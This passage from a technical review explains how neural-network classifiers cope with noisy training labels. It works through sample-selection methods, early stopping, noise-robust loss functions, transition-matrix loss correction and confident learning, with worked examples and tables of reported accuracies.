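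The replacement labels come from networks trained on the same noisy data, so they can repeat the original errors. Fan and Li examined the CIFAR-100N labels that this kind of method rated most likely to be correct. The predicted label matched the recorded label 99.7% of the time, but matched the true label only 74.7% of the time.

Their own method, TRACE, judges the recorded label and the prediction separately. Let a be its trust in the recorded label, based on the loss, on whether two networks agree, and on whether the image keeps the same neighbors from early to late layers. Let s be its trust in the prediction, which by default is the highest class probability. The prediction then gets the weight

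b = (1 − a)s

For example, suppose a = 0.1 and the network's best guess has a probability of only 0.4. If all the weight taken from the label went to the prediction, the prediction would get a weight of 0.9. TRACE gives it 0.36, and the example counts for less overall because a + b is only 0.46.

| Dataset | DivideMix | DivideMix with TRACE |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 80% symmetric noise | 59.6% | 61.0% |
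| CIFAR-10N, worst labels | 89.2% | 89.8% |
| CIFAR-100N | 55.2% | 56.0% |
| WebVision | 77.4% | 78.2% |
| Clothing1M | 74.8% | 77.6% |

TRACE's gains are consistent but mostly small. The largest is on Clothing1M, where Fan and Li caution that their comparison with other add-on methods isn't strictly controlled. The experimental setup can affect accuracy far more than TRACE does. DivideMix scored 55.2% on CIFAR-100N in Fan and Li's experiments but 71.1% in those by Wei and colleagues, who used a larger network.

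TRACE also can't detect a prediction that is confident and wrong. Fan and Li added TRACE to another relabeling method, RoLR, and checked the replacement labels for mislabeled images that the method treated as unreliable. The share of correct replacements rose from 72.9% to 84.7% on CIFAR-100 with 50% symmetric noise, but only from 59.7% to 60.4% on CIFAR-100N.

### Rare but correct examples

A method that discards examples with large losses may also discard unusual examples with correct labels, which can be valuable to memorize. Suppose 1,000 photographs labeled "dog" include 200 that show other animals and 20 that show hairless dogs. If the network has learned only the common breeds, the hairless dogs may have the largest losses. Keeping the 800 photographs with the smallest losses would then remove all 20 hairless dogs and keep 20 photographs with wrong labels. The remaining labels would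 be 97.5% correct, but the network would have no hairless dogs to learn from.

In *ChronoSelect*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) try to reduce this problem by tracking how predictions change. For each image, their method stores four running averages of the network's past predictions, from older to more recent. It treats a label as correct if the loss falls from each average to the next and the network's predictions agree on two altered copies of the image. If the loss falls but the predictions disagree, it treats the image as borderline and keeps the label, but uses a loss function that is less sensitive to errors. Otherwise it ignores the label and trains the network only to give consistent predictions for the image.

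So a photo of a hairless dog can keep its label even if the network learns it slowly. But the loss on a wrong label also falls steadily once the network starts to memorize it, so this rule may accept wrong labels late in training.

### Early stopping with noisy labels

A simpler method is to stop training before the network memorizes the wrong labels. This usually requires a validation set, held-out examples for checking progress, whose labels may also be noisy. To test whether these noisy labels matter, Toner and Storkey measured accuracy on them after every epoch, stopped training when it hadn't improved for ten epochs, and kept the network with the highest accuracy.

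Across ten noisy datasets and six loss functions, this method did as well, within the uncertainty of the results, as using clean validation labels to decide when to stop in 93% of cases. On MNIST with symmetric noise and cross-entropy loss, both methods reached about 88% clean test accuracy, while training to the end reached 34%.

The method stopped working when the correct class was no longer the most common label. Noisy and clean validation labels gave nearly the same results up to a noise rate of 0.9 for symmetric noise on Fashion-MNIST and 0.33 for asymmetric noise on MNIST. Above those rates, the results diverged immediately.

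On CIFAR-10 with asymmetric noise, training to the end gave a higher average accuracy than stopping early for all six loss functions. Using clean validation labels didn't fix this, so noise in the validation set wasn't the main cause. The early-stopped runs ended after ten epochs without improvement, which may have been too soon.

High noise also requires a large validation set. With ten classes and 80% symmetric noise, a five-point gain in clean accuracy raises accuracy on the noisy labels by only 0.56 points. With 5,000 validation images, the standard error of the noisy accuracy is about as large as that 0.56-point increase.

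### Why there was no error peak

The robustness results are compatible with the error peak because the experiments used different amounts of data and training time. Nakkiran and colleagues kept the number of images fixed, replaced correct labels with wrong ones, and trained for 4,000 epochs. Rolnick and colleagues kept the correct labels and added noisy examples, so their training sets grew with the noise, and a larger training set takes a larger network to fit exactly.

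In linear regression, adding examples can more than make up for noisier labels. With d = 100 parameters, n = 110 examples and a noise variance of 0.25, the earlier formula gives an excess error of 2.5. With 11,000 examples and a noise variance of 10, it gives 0.09.

Rolnick and colleagues also repeated the same images with conflicting labels. No classifier can give one image two different labels, so their networks couldn't interpolate. However, the robustness didn't depend on repeating images. In a smaller test with 2,500 clean labels, accuracy was almost the same when the noisy labels were on different images.

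If a network can fit the wrong labels, how well it predicts depends on when training stops. In Baygorrea and Gomes's MNIST experiments, even the networks trained with 80% label noise predicted well until they began to memorize the wrong labels.

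## Which loss functions resist label noise?

Some loss functions make a network slower to memorize wrong labels. For a few of them, symmetric noise provably doesn't change which model has the lowest expected loss. But with any of them, a network able to interpolate can still lower its training loss by fitting the wrong labels.

### Why cross-entropy favors wrong labels

Let p be the probability that a network gives to an example's recorded label. Cross-entropy loss is −ln p, and its gradient with respect to the network's parameters is

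−(1/p) ∇p

where ∇p is the gradient of p itself. Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, point out that the factor 1/p gives more weight to examples whose labels the network considers unlikely. This weight is 1.1 when p = 0.9 and 100 when p = 0.01.

The extra weight helps the network learn what it still gets wrong if every label is correct. If some labels are wrong, the extra weight becomes harmful once the network has learned most of the correct ones, because many of the examples that still have a low p are mislabeled. On CIFAR-10 with 40% noise, Zhang and Sabuncu found that the average p of mislabeled training images stayed low at first, then grew quickly as the network began to overfit.

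### The symmetry condition

Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, found a condition under which symmetric noise leaves the best model unchanged. Take one example with true label y, and let L_k be the loss that the network's prediction would receive if the recorded label were k. Under symmetric noise, the expected loss on this example is

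(1 − ρ)L_y + (ρ/(K − 1)) Σ_{k≠y} L_k

Suppose that the losses for all K labels always add up to the same constant C, whatever the network predicts. The sum over the wrong labels is then C − L_y, and the expected loss becomes

(1 − ρK/(K − 1))L_y + ρC/(K − 1)

Averaging over all possible examples gives the risk, or expected loss:

noisy risk = (1 − ρK/(K − 1)) × clean risk + ρC/(K − 1)

When ρ is below (K − 1)/K, the slope is positive, so the model with the lowest noisy risk also has the lowest clean risk. The earlier formula for noisy test error is a special case with C = K − 1, because a classifier's answer is wrong under K − 1 of the K possible labels.

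Mean absolute error meets the condition. It adds up the absolute differences between the predicted probabilities and a target of 1 for the recorded label and 0 for the rest. This equals 2(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of the recorded label. Summed over all K possible labels, the loss is always 2K − 2, or 18 for ten classes. Cross-entropy has no such constant sum. If a network gives all ten classes equal probability, its losses add up to 23.0. If it gives one class 0.91 and the others 0.01 each, they add up to 41.5. With cross-entropy, wrong labels therefore penalize confident predictions more than cautious ones.

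The guarantee is weaker for other kinds of noise. For class-conditional noise, Ghosh and colleagues require the best model to have zero clean risk and each wrong label to be less likely than the correct one. If the noise rate varies between examples but the wrong labels are equally likely, the clean risk can grow by a factor of up to 1/(1 − ρ_max K/(K − 1)), where ρ_max is the highest noise rate. With ten classes and a highest rate of 60%, that factor is 3.

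In their experiments on MNIST with 60% symmetric noise, absolute error reached 98.0% test accuracy and cross-entropy 58.9%. On CIFAR-10, both reached 78.1% without added noise, but at 60% noise absolute error fell to 53.3% and cross-entropy to 30.8%. Absolute error lost about 25 points even though the noise hadn't changed which model had the lowest risk. Squared error, which is bounded but not symmetric, did almost as well as absolute error at 60% noise on both datasets (97.7% and 52.6%), but it did worse than cross-entropy on a set of news articles.

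### The price of absolute error

A classification network computes a score for each class and converts the scores to probabilities. The derivative of the loss with respect to the recorded class's score measures how strongly an example pulls the network toward its label. The size of this pull is

1 − p for cross-entropy

2p(1 − p) for absolute error

At p = 0.9, the pull is 0.10 for cross-entropy and 0.18 for absolute error. At p = 0.01, it is 0.99 for cross-entropy and 0.02 for absolute error. Cross-entropy therefore pulls about ten times as hard on the difficult example as on the easy one, while absolute error pulls about a ninth as hard. Zhang and Sabuncu describe absolute error as treating every example equally. That is true of the factor in front of ∇p, but ∇p itself is very small when p is close to zero.

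When the network assigns an example's label a probability of only p = 0.01, that example hardly affects training. The loss is designed to do this for mislabeled examples, such as a dog labeled "cat", but a correctly labeled hairless dog with the same p has just as little effect.

Absolute error also makes training hard to start when there are many classes. An untrained network gives each class a probability of about 1/K, so the initial pull is 0.18 with ten classes but 0.02 with 100. This is probably one reason absolute error did so badly on CIFAR-100 in Zhang and Sabuncu's tests, even with no added noise. Its best accuracy in 2,000 epochs was 38.3%, while cross-entropy reached 39.9% after seven epochs.

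### Generalized and symmetric cross-entropy

Zhang and Sabuncu's compromise, generalized cross-entropy, is

(1 − p^q)/q

where q lies between 0 and 1. As q approaches 0, this becomes cross-entropy, and at q = 1 it is half the absolute error. They used q = 0.7 in most experiments. With ten classes, the losses for all the labels then add up to between 11.4 and 12.9, so the symmetry condition nearly holds.

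*Symmetric Cross Entropy for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2019) starts from a different problem: cross-entropy can underfit some classes while overfitting others. On CIFAR-10 with 40% noise, test accuracy was over 90% for the easiest class but about 60% for the hardest. Average confidence was only about 0.5 even for correctly labeled training images of the hardest class.

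They added a second term, reverse cross-entropy, which swaps the roles of the prediction and the label. This requires the logarithm of zero, which they replace with a negative constant A. The term then simplifies to −A(1 − p), a rescaled absolute error, and the full loss is

−α ln p − βA(1 − p)

where α and β set the balance. Despite its name, symmetric cross-entropy doesn't meet the symmetry condition, because only the second term does. The table compares the pulls, using Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 settings of α = 0.1, β = 1 and A = −4.

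| Loss | Pull at p = 0.01 | Pull at p = 0.9 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.99 | 0.10 | 9.9 |
| Generalized, q = 0.7 | 0.039 | 0.093 | 0.42 |
| Symmetric | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Absolute error | 0.020 | 0.18 | 0.11 |

The ratio matters more than the overall size of the gradients, since a higher learning rate can make up for small gradients.

### Normalized and combined losses

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Normalized Loss Functions for Deep Learning with Noisy Labels*, showed that any loss becomes symmetric if it is divided by its sum over all K labels. For cross-entropy, this gives

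ln p_y / Σ ln p_k

where p_y is the probability of the recorded label and the sum covers every class. On CIFAR-100 with 60% noise, this loss prevented overfitting, but the network learned so little that its accuracy was lower than with ordinary cross-entropy.

Ma and colleagues blame the denominator, which can grow without any improvement in p_y. It is smallest when the other classes share the remaining probability evenly, although they say it is largest then. Suppose a network gives a dog photograph a probability of 0.40 for "dog" and 0.067 for each of the nine other classes. The normalized loss is 0.036. If the network keeps "dog" at 0.40 but moves to 0.52 for "cat" and 0.01 for each of the other eight, the loss falls to 0.024, although the top answer is now wrong.

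One remedy is to add two robust losses together. The "active" loss is written only in terms of the recorded label's probability, while the "passive" loss also includes the other classes. A typical pair is normalized cross-entropy and reverse cross-entropy.

The distinction between active and passive losses depends on how the formula is written. They classify absolute error as passive, although it is a function of p alone because probabilities add up to 1, and generalized cross-entropy as active, although it is proportional to absolute error at q = 1. Still, pairing an active loss with a passive one worked better in their tests than pairing two active or two passive losses, possibly because normalized cross-entropy, like ordinary cross-entropy, has a larger gradient on difficult examples than on easy ones, while the other term provides most of the gradient once p is moderate.

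The next table shows test accuracy at a nominal 60% symmetric noise. Only results in the same row can be compared safely, because the networks and training settings differed between rows.

| Dataset | Experiments by | Cross-entropy | Generalized | Symmetric | Normalized + reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Zhang and Sabuncu | 74.1% | 82.5% | | |
| CIFAR-10 | Wang and colleagues | 66.6% | 75.2% | 80.1% | |
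| CIFAR-10 | Ma and colleagues | 40.9% | 72.0% | 66.1% | 79.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Zhang and Sabuncu | 37.4% | 53.2% | | |
| CIFAR-100 | Wang and colleagues | 25.4% | 36.2% | 41.5% | |
| CIFAR-100 | Ma and colleagues | 22.2% | 45.2% | 22.4% | 47.1% |

Zhang and Sabuncu reported accuracy at the epoch with the best validation score, which hides much of the later damage from cross-entropy.

Symmetric cross-entropy beat ordinary cross-entropy by 16 points on CIFAR-100 in one set of experiments and by almost nothing in another. For this dataset, Wang and colleagues set α = 6 and β = 0.1, so the loss was mostly cross-entropy multiplied by six. Some of their gain may therefore come from larger gradients, which act like a higher learning rate, rather than from the robust term.

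The gains are smaller when the noise isn't symmetric. On Clothing1M, whose labels come from shopping websites, symmetric cross-entropy reached 71.0%, compared with 68.8% for cross-entropy. When Zhang and Sabuncu moved 40% of the labels in certain CIFAR-10 classes to a look-alike class, generalized cross-entropy scored 76.7%, below the 80.1% of cross-entropy. (A loss corrected with the true transition matrix, an approach covered in the next section, reached 88.1%.)

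Later papers also combine two loss terms. *Active Negative Loss* (2024) also starts from the finding that normalized losses underfit on their own. *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (2025) derives both terms from a single measure of the distance between probability distributions, so they need not be chosen separately.

Robust losses can also supplement methods that find and replace wrong labels. *Weed Out, Then Harvest* (2025) uses LoRA adapters to flag suspicious labels and GPT-4o to relabel them. Some of the new labels are still wrong, so the method trains on them with reverse cross-entropy. Using this loss instead of ordinary cross-entropy raised accuracy by 1 to 2 points in all 16 comparisons.

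### Random flips and convex losses

A linear classifier with a convex loss is easy to train because training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. But Philip Long and Rocco Servedio proved in *Random Classification Noise Defeats All Convex Potential Boosters* (2010) that randomly flipped labels can make most of the usual convex losses fail.

Their result covers two-class problems, where the label y is 1 or −1 and the sign of the score v is the predicted label. A convex potential is a convex loss that depends only on yv and falls toward zero as yv grows. One example is logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−yv)), which is cross-entropy for two classes.

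A small dataset built like theirs shows the problem. Four dogs have the measurements (1, 0), (0.05, 0.25), (0.05, −0.05) and (0.05, −0.05). Four wolves have the same measurements with the signs reversed. A classifier with weights 1 and 0 gets all eight right.

Suppose the training set contains many copies of each animal and 20% of the labels are flipped at random. Minimizing the logistic loss gives weights of about 1.64 and 2.60. The two dogs at (0.05, −0.05) then have a negative score, so the classifier labels them as wolves, and it makes the opposite mistake on the matching wolves. It misclassifies half of the animals, which is no better than guessing.

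The animals with large measurements cause this. With a large first weight, the flipped copies of the dog at (1, 0) would be wrong by a wide margin and add a lot to the loss. The other dogs have small measurements, so they need large weights to get a clearly positive score. Fitting therefore increases the second weight, which raises the score of the dog at (0.05, 0.25) but puts the two at (0.05, −0.05) on the wrong side of the boundary.

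### The unhinged loss

van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015), in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, found a convex loss that avoids this result. Their unhinged loss is

1 − yv

The unhinged loss is 1 − v for a positive label and 1 + v for a negative one, where v is the classifier's score. The two always add up to 2, so the loss meets the symmetry condition. It has no lower bound, so it isn't a convex potential, and the learner has to limit the length of the weight vector to keep the solution finite.

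The best weights then point in the same direction as the average of y times the measurements. In the dog and wolf example this direction is (1.15, 0.15), which classifies all eight animals correctly. Random flips multiply the average by 1 − 2ρ, which shrinks it but leaves its direction unchanged.

van Rooyen and colleagues proved that, apart from rescaling and adding constants, no other convex loss satisfies the two-class symmetry condition. They also showed that a strong penalty on large weights makes many standard convex losses behave like the unhinged loss.

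But resistance to noise doesn't make a classifier accurate. If the second dog's measurements were (0.05, 5), the average would point mostly along the second measurement. A classifier trained with the unhinged loss would then misclassify the dogs at (0.05, −0.05) even if every label were correct.

Lemire Paquin and colleagues extended the unhinged loss to K classes. They showed that any loss splits into a symmetric part and a part that doesn't depend on the label. For cross-entropy, the symmetric part is

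−z_y + (1/K) Σ z_k

where z_k is the score for class k. Symmetric noise multiplies the expected value of this part by 1 − ρK/(K − 1) and leaves the other part at full strength. The other part is smallest when all the scores are equal, so noise makes cross-entropy favor less confident predictions.

The symmetric part on its own is the multi-class unhinged loss. It is the only convex symmetric loss that treats all classes alike and never increases when the recorded class's score increases. Its pull is 1 − 1/K for every p, so it doesn't shrink on difficult examples as absolute error's pull does. Lemire Paquin and colleagues also combine it with absolute error and report accuracies competitive with those of earlier robust losses.

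### From expected loss to a finite training set

Long and Servedio's counterexample depends on a limited model. Van Rooyen and colleagues show that if a model can represent any function and has unlimited data, standard losses also lead to the right classifier under random label flips. Large networks are much closer to this case than linear classifiers are. Cross-entropy's lack of symmetry therefore can't fully explain why it does so badly with large networks, and much of the problem must come from the finite training set.

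With a finite training set and one recorded label per image, a network can bring cross-entropy, absolute error and all the compromises above close to zero by giving every recorded label a probability close to 1. At ρ = 0.4, a network that is certain of every correct answer has an average absolute error of 0.8 on its training labels, while one that has memorized those labels has an error near zero, so minimizing even this symmetric loss favors memorization.

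Ghosh and colleagues give a guarantee for finite samples. Like the classical guarantees, it requires a VC dimension that is small compared with the number of training examples, so it doesn't help with networks that can interpolate.

Robust losses help such networks mainly by reducing the influence of examples with a low p, which delays memorization but doesn't always prevent it. In one comparison, Zhang and Sabuncu trained a small convolutional network for 100 epochs on CIFAR-10 with 40% label noise. Its final accuracy was 64.8% with generalized cross-entropy, only slightly above the 62.4% with ordinary cross-entropy. They attribute the small gain to overfitting. Training with absolute error still gave 74.3% accuracy.

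A truncated version of generalized cross-entropy did best, at 79.1%. Its loss is constant when p is below 0.5, so those examples contribute no gradient to training. This is a form of small-loss selection and, like other such methods, it can discard rare but correctly labelled examples.

Ma and colleagues saw no overfitting with their normalized losses in runs of 120 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 200 on CIFAR-100. But *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) reports that generalized cross-entropy and a more recent normalized pair improve quickly, then level off or get worse in several noisy settings. Xue and colleagues found that robust training methods can worsen the late rise in error in very wide networks, so greater width doesn't reliably help.

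## Can the noise be estimated and corrected for?

If researchers know how often annotators confuse each pair of classes, they can adjust the loss so that, with unlimited data, training on noisy labels gives the same model as training on correct ones. These rates make up the transition matrix T. Researchers usually don't know T, so they have to estimate it from the noisy data. Even with the exact matrix, a large network can memorize wrong labels.

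Suppose annotators label 20% of dogs "cat" and 30% of cats "dog". The rows of T are then (0.8, 0.2) for dogs and (0.3, 0.7) for cats.

### Removing the noise from the loss

Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, describe two corrections. Backward correction replaces the loss for each recorded label with a new one, chosen so that the noise cancels out on average. Let ℓ_dog and ℓ_cat be the losses that a prediction would receive under the two labels, and ℓ′_dog and ℓ′_cat the corrected losses. For the average over noisy labels to equal the loss under the correct label, they must satisfy

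0.8 ℓ′_dog + 0.2 ℓ′_cat = ℓ_dog

0.3 ℓ′_dog + 0.7 ℓ′_cat = ℓ_cat

In matrix form this is Tℓ′ = ℓ, so ℓ′ = T⁻¹ℓ. The inverse has rows (1.4, −0.4) and (−0.6, 1.6), which gives

ℓ′_dog = 1.4 ℓ_dog − 0.4 ℓ_cat

ℓ′_cat = −0.6 ℓ_dog + 1.6 ℓ_cat

The negative weights cancel the effect of wrong labels. The 20% of dogs labeled "cat" each contribute 1.6 ℓ_cat, which penalizes the model for not predicting "cat". The other 80% each subtract 0.4 ℓ_cat, so the two groups' totals cancel.

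For example, suppose a network gives a dog a probability of 0.9 for "dog". Its cross-entropy loss is 0.11 under the label "dog" and 2.30 under "cat", and the corrected losses are −0.77 and 3.62. Their 80–20 average is 0.11, the same as the loss under the correct label. The correction is unbiased in this sense for any loss and any prediction. (Label smoothing, covered in the next section, makes the opposite adjustment and gives the other classes small positive weights.)

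Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues had already derived the two-class version in *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013). Their formula divides by 1 − ρ_dog − ρ_cat, where ρ_dog and ρ_cat are the two flip rates. This is the determinant of T, which is 0.5 here. The gap between the corrected losses for the two labels is the original gap divided by the determinant, so a small determinant makes the loss depend heavily on which label an example happened to get. A later section explains the counterpart of this correction for human preference data.

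If annotators labeled 70% of cats "dog" instead of 30%, the determinant of T would be 0.1 and the weights would be 3, −2, −7 and 8. The corrected loss would still be right on average, but its standard deviation for a dog would be five times as large, so the same precision would take 25 times as many photographs. At 80%, both rows of T would be (0.8, 0.2), so the labels would contain no information about the true class and T would have no inverse.

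With two classes, researchers can also correct for the noise without using negative weights. In the original example, a photograph that is equally likely to show a dog or a cat gets the label "dog" 55% of the time. A classifier trained on the noisy labels should therefore answer "dog" only if it gives that label a probability above 55%. Natarajan and colleagues prove that weighting mistakes on examples labeled "dog" by 0.45 and mistakes on those labeled "cat" by 0.55 achieves this. The weights sum to 1, so researchers who don't know the flip rates can tune a single number on held-out data.

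### Adding the noise to the predictions

Forward correction changes the predictions instead. If the network gives a photograph a probability of 0.9 for "dog" and 0.1 for "cat", annotators should label it "dog" with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75. The loss then compares this figure with the recorded label. For a recorded label j, it is

−ln Σ_i T_ij p_i

where p_i is the network's probability for true class i.

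With unlimited data, this loss is lowest when the predicted label frequencies match the real ones. Annotators label 80% of dogs "dog", and the network can match that only by giving dogs a probability of 1 for "dog". More generally, if T has an inverse, only the correct class probabilities produce the right label frequencies.

This guarantee is weaker than unbiasedness because only the best model stays the same, not the loss of every model. But the loss is never negative, and in this example it never exceeds −ln 0.2, or 1.61. A wrong label can therefore affect training less than under backward correction, whose loss has no upper or lower limit.

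### Estimating the matrix from clear examples

Patrini and colleagues estimate T from anchor points, examples whose true class is nearly certain. If a photograph certainly shows a dog, its label is "dog" with probability 0.8 and "cat" with probability 0.2, which is the first row of T. The method has three steps:

1. Train an ordinary network on the noisy labels.
2. For each class, find the photograph to which the network gives the highest probability of that label.
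3. Use the network's probabilities for that photograph as the row of T for that class.

They often used the photograph at the 97th percentile instead of the highest-ranked one. The table shows test accuracy under heavy asymmetric noise. In the image datasets, 60% of the labels in each affected class were changed to another class, usually a similar one. In IMDB, a set of film reviews with two classes, 40% of the labels in one class and 5% in the other were wrong.

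| Dataset | No correction | Backward, true T | Backward, estimated T | Forward, true T | Forward, estimated T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 53.0% | 93.0% | 67.4% | 97.3% | 64.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 32-layer ResNet | 53.6% | 74.3% | 66.7% | 87.6% | 77.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 17.1% | 36.8% | 18.5% | 68.4% | 15.9% |
| IMDB, recurrent network | 71.4% | 83.6% | 82.3% | 84.7% | 84.2% |

On CIFAR-100, forward correction with the true matrix did as well as ordinary training without added noise (68.5%), although the most common label was wrong for every class. Knowing T therefore removes the requirement that the correct label be the most common one. With the estimated matrix, forward correction did slightly worse than no correction. (The CIFAR figures come from single runs.)

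Much of this failure probably comes from how the method chooses anchor points. The CIFAR-100 noise relabels 60% of beavers as "dolphin", while only 40% of dolphins keep that label. The photograph most likely to be labeled "dolphin" is therefore a beaver, so the method puts the beaver's label probabilities in the dolphin row.

Memorization is another problem, because a network that has memorized its training labels gives each of them a probability close to 1. A noise estimate based on its predictions for the training images would therefore be close to zero.

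In *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification*, De Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026) train a classifier for each class to select a group of examples in which that label is as common as possible, subject to a minimum group size. They then count the labels in the group, using data that the classifier didn't train on. If 160 of 200 selected photographs have the label "dog" and 40 have the label "cat", the estimated row of the transition matrix for dogs is (0.8, 0.2). This method avoids relying on the predicted probabilities for a single example.

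They prove a bound on the error for finite samples, which they believe is the first for this problem. Part of the error comes from examples of other classes in the group, and the rest shrinks as one over the square root of the group's size. On MNIST and a dataset of letters, their method's error kept falling as the training set grew, while the anchor-point method's error levelled off. But they assume that each label is more common in its own class than in any other, so their method wouldn't solve the beaver problem. It also needs at least one classifier per class and may struggle with rare classes.

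A good estimate of T doesn't guarantee a large gain on real data. For Clothing1M, Patrini and colleagues estimated the matrix from 50,000 images that had both noisy and verified labels. Forward correction raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.8%. Training on the 50,000 verified labels alone gave 75.2%, and using them to fine-tune the forward-corrected network gave 80.4%.

### Confident learning

Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, estimate the noise by counting examples that a model confidently assigns to another class. They first divide the data into four parts and predict the labels in each part with a model trained on the other three. This prevents the model from repeating labels it has memorized.

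Each class then gets its own threshold, which is the average probability the model assigns to that class among examples with that label. Suppose the thresholds are 0.7 for "dog" and 0.6 for "cat". If the model assigns a photograph labeled "dog" a probability of 0.65 for "cat", the method counts it as a mislabeled cat. If the probabilities are instead 0.55 for "cat" and 0.45 for "dog", neither reaches its threshold, and the method leaves the photograph out of the count. Separate thresholds help when the model is more confident about some classes than others.

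Researchers can calculate T from the counts after rescaling them to match the number of examples with each label. If the table contains 400 dogs labeled "dog" and 100 dogs labeled "cat", the row for dogs in T is (0.8, 0.2). Researchers can also remove the examples that the method flags as mislabeled and train a new model on the rest.

On CIFAR-10, this raised test accuracy from 60.2% to 86.7% with 40% asymmetric noise, but only from 27.0% to 32.4% with 70% noise. At 20% noise, the method found 86% of the wrong labels, but a third of the labels it flagged were correct, so deleting every flagged example would also remove many useful ones.

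The flags are harder to interpret on real data. Northcutt and colleagues checked 500 flagged ImageNet images and found some kind of problem with 58%, but these included images that fit several classes and images from overlapping classes, such as "tub" and "bathtub". *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that the errors that confident learning flags on CIFAR-10 don't match well with those that people recognize.

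*FedEFC* (2025) combines a similar count with forward correction when many devices train a shared model without pooling their data. The devices estimate their matrices after an initial period of training, which ends before the model can memorize too many wrong labels.

### When error rates vary between examples

With instance-dependent noise, each input x has its own matrix T(x). As *Confidence Scores Make Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning Possible* (2020) explains, researchers then have to estimate K² functions of the input instead of K² numbers.

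One label per example isn't enough to determine these functions. Suppose annotators label photographs of a certain kind "dog" 60% of the time. The photographs may all show dogs, with 40% of the labels wrong, or 60% may show dogs, with every label correct. If the error rates were the same for every dog, the rate measured on clearer photographs could show which is true. Under instance-dependent noise, the error rate for clear photographs can't be used to infer the rate for ambiguous ones.

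More labels for each photograph can help. *InstanT* (2023) reproduces a proof by Yang Liu and colleagues that three independent, informative labels are enough to identify T(x), but two are not. The table shows why, using a group of photographs that share the same error rates.

| | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs that show dogs | 50% | 80% |
| Dogs labeled "dog" | 80% | 67.5% |
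| Cats labeled "dog" | 30% | 5% |
| One annotator says "dog" | 55% | 55% |
| Two annotators both say "dog" | 36.5% | 36.5% |
| Three annotators all say "dog" | 27.0% | 24.6% |

Distinguishing these explanations requires at least three labels per photograph, however many photographs there are. Three are enough if annotators make their mistakes independently, but in the human labels for CIFAR-10, workers agreed on wrong labels far more often than they would have if their mistakes were independent.

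*Clusterability as an Alternative to Anchor Points When Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) gets three labels for each example without hiring more annotators, by combining the example's own label with those of its two nearest neighbors. This works only if the neighbors usually belong to the same true class as the example.

Other methods restrict how T(x) can vary. *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2022) assumes that similar examples have similar matrices. *Part-dependent Label Noise* (2020) builds each matrix as a weighted mixture of matrices for parts of the input, and still uses anchor points to learn them. These assumptions may be reasonable, but one noisy label per example isn't enough to tell which is right, because different matrices can fit the same labels equally well.

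### Memorization with a perfect matrix

Loss correction does worse than methods that select examples, and researchers usually attribute this to poor estimates of T. *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* (Feng, Zhi and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation by giving networks the exact matrix. With forward correction, test accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 at first rose above that of ordinary training, but as training continued, it fell to the same level.

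The loss for a single photograph shows why. If a dog has the label "cat", its forward-corrected loss is

−ln(0.2 p_dog + 0.7 p_cat)

The corrected loss is lowest when p_cat = 1, so training still pushes a network that can fit each photograph separately to memorize the wrong label, though less strongly. At p_cat = 0.1, the gradient with respect to the score for "cat" has magnitude 0.18, compared with 0.90 for ordinary cross-entropy.

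Feng and colleagues prove that forward correction and ordinary training end with the same accuracy under symmetric noise if the network memorizes the whole training set. Their proof assumes that the training set contains every possible input exactly once. The result therefore describes predictions on memorized images. It applies to new images only if the network gives them labels it memorized for other images, as the nearest-neighbor rule does.

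The result also depends on the type of noise. In Patrini and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiment, 60% of the training images labeled "dolphin" are beavers. A network that fully minimized the forward-corrected loss would classify them all as beavers and be right about 60% of them, compared with 40% if it memorized the recorded labels.

*Label Noise* (2023) proposes limiting memorization by stopping the training loss from falling too far. In the dog and cat example, with equal numbers of each, a perfect classifier has an average forward-corrected loss of 0.56, while one that memorizes every label reaches 0.28. A training loss well below 0.56 is therefore a sign of memorization. *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026) instead uses the forward-corrected network's predictions to revise the labels gradually.

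Feng and colleagues combined forward correction with pretraining that uses no labels and with Mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels. Freezing the pretrained layers gave 82.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a nominal 90% symmetric noise, against 76.0% for DivideMix. DivideMix beat their best version at 50% noise (94.6% to 88.8%) and on Clothing1M (74.8% to 72.2%). At 20% noise, Mixup alone matched their best result of 95.6%, so the correction may have contributed little there.

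Collecting several labels for each image helps more directly, because a network can no longer fit them all by memorizing one answer. If ten annotators label a picture of a dog and seven say "dog", the forward-corrected loss is lowest at p_dog = 0.8, so the top answer is still correct. When Feng and colleagues increased the number of labels per CIFAR-10 image from one to ten, accuracy with the exact matrix rose steadily and approached the accuracy of a method that perfectly identifies the correctly labeled examples.

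## Do soft targets and distillation protect against label noise?

Soft targets help when a network has memorized few of the wrong labels, but they help much less once it has memorized most of them. A soft target spreads probability over several classes instead of putting it all on the recorded label. Label smoothing spreads it the same way for every example, while distillation uses the probabilities predicted by another model.

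### Label smoothing

Label smoothing at strength α keeps a weight of 1 − α on the recorded label and shares α equally among all K classes, including the recorded one. With ten classes and α = 0.1, a photograph labeled "dog" has a target of 0.91 for "dog" and 0.01 for each other class. On clean data, smoothing often raises accuracy slightly. *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2019) lists an ImageNet result in which smoothing cut the error rate from 23.1% to 22.8%.

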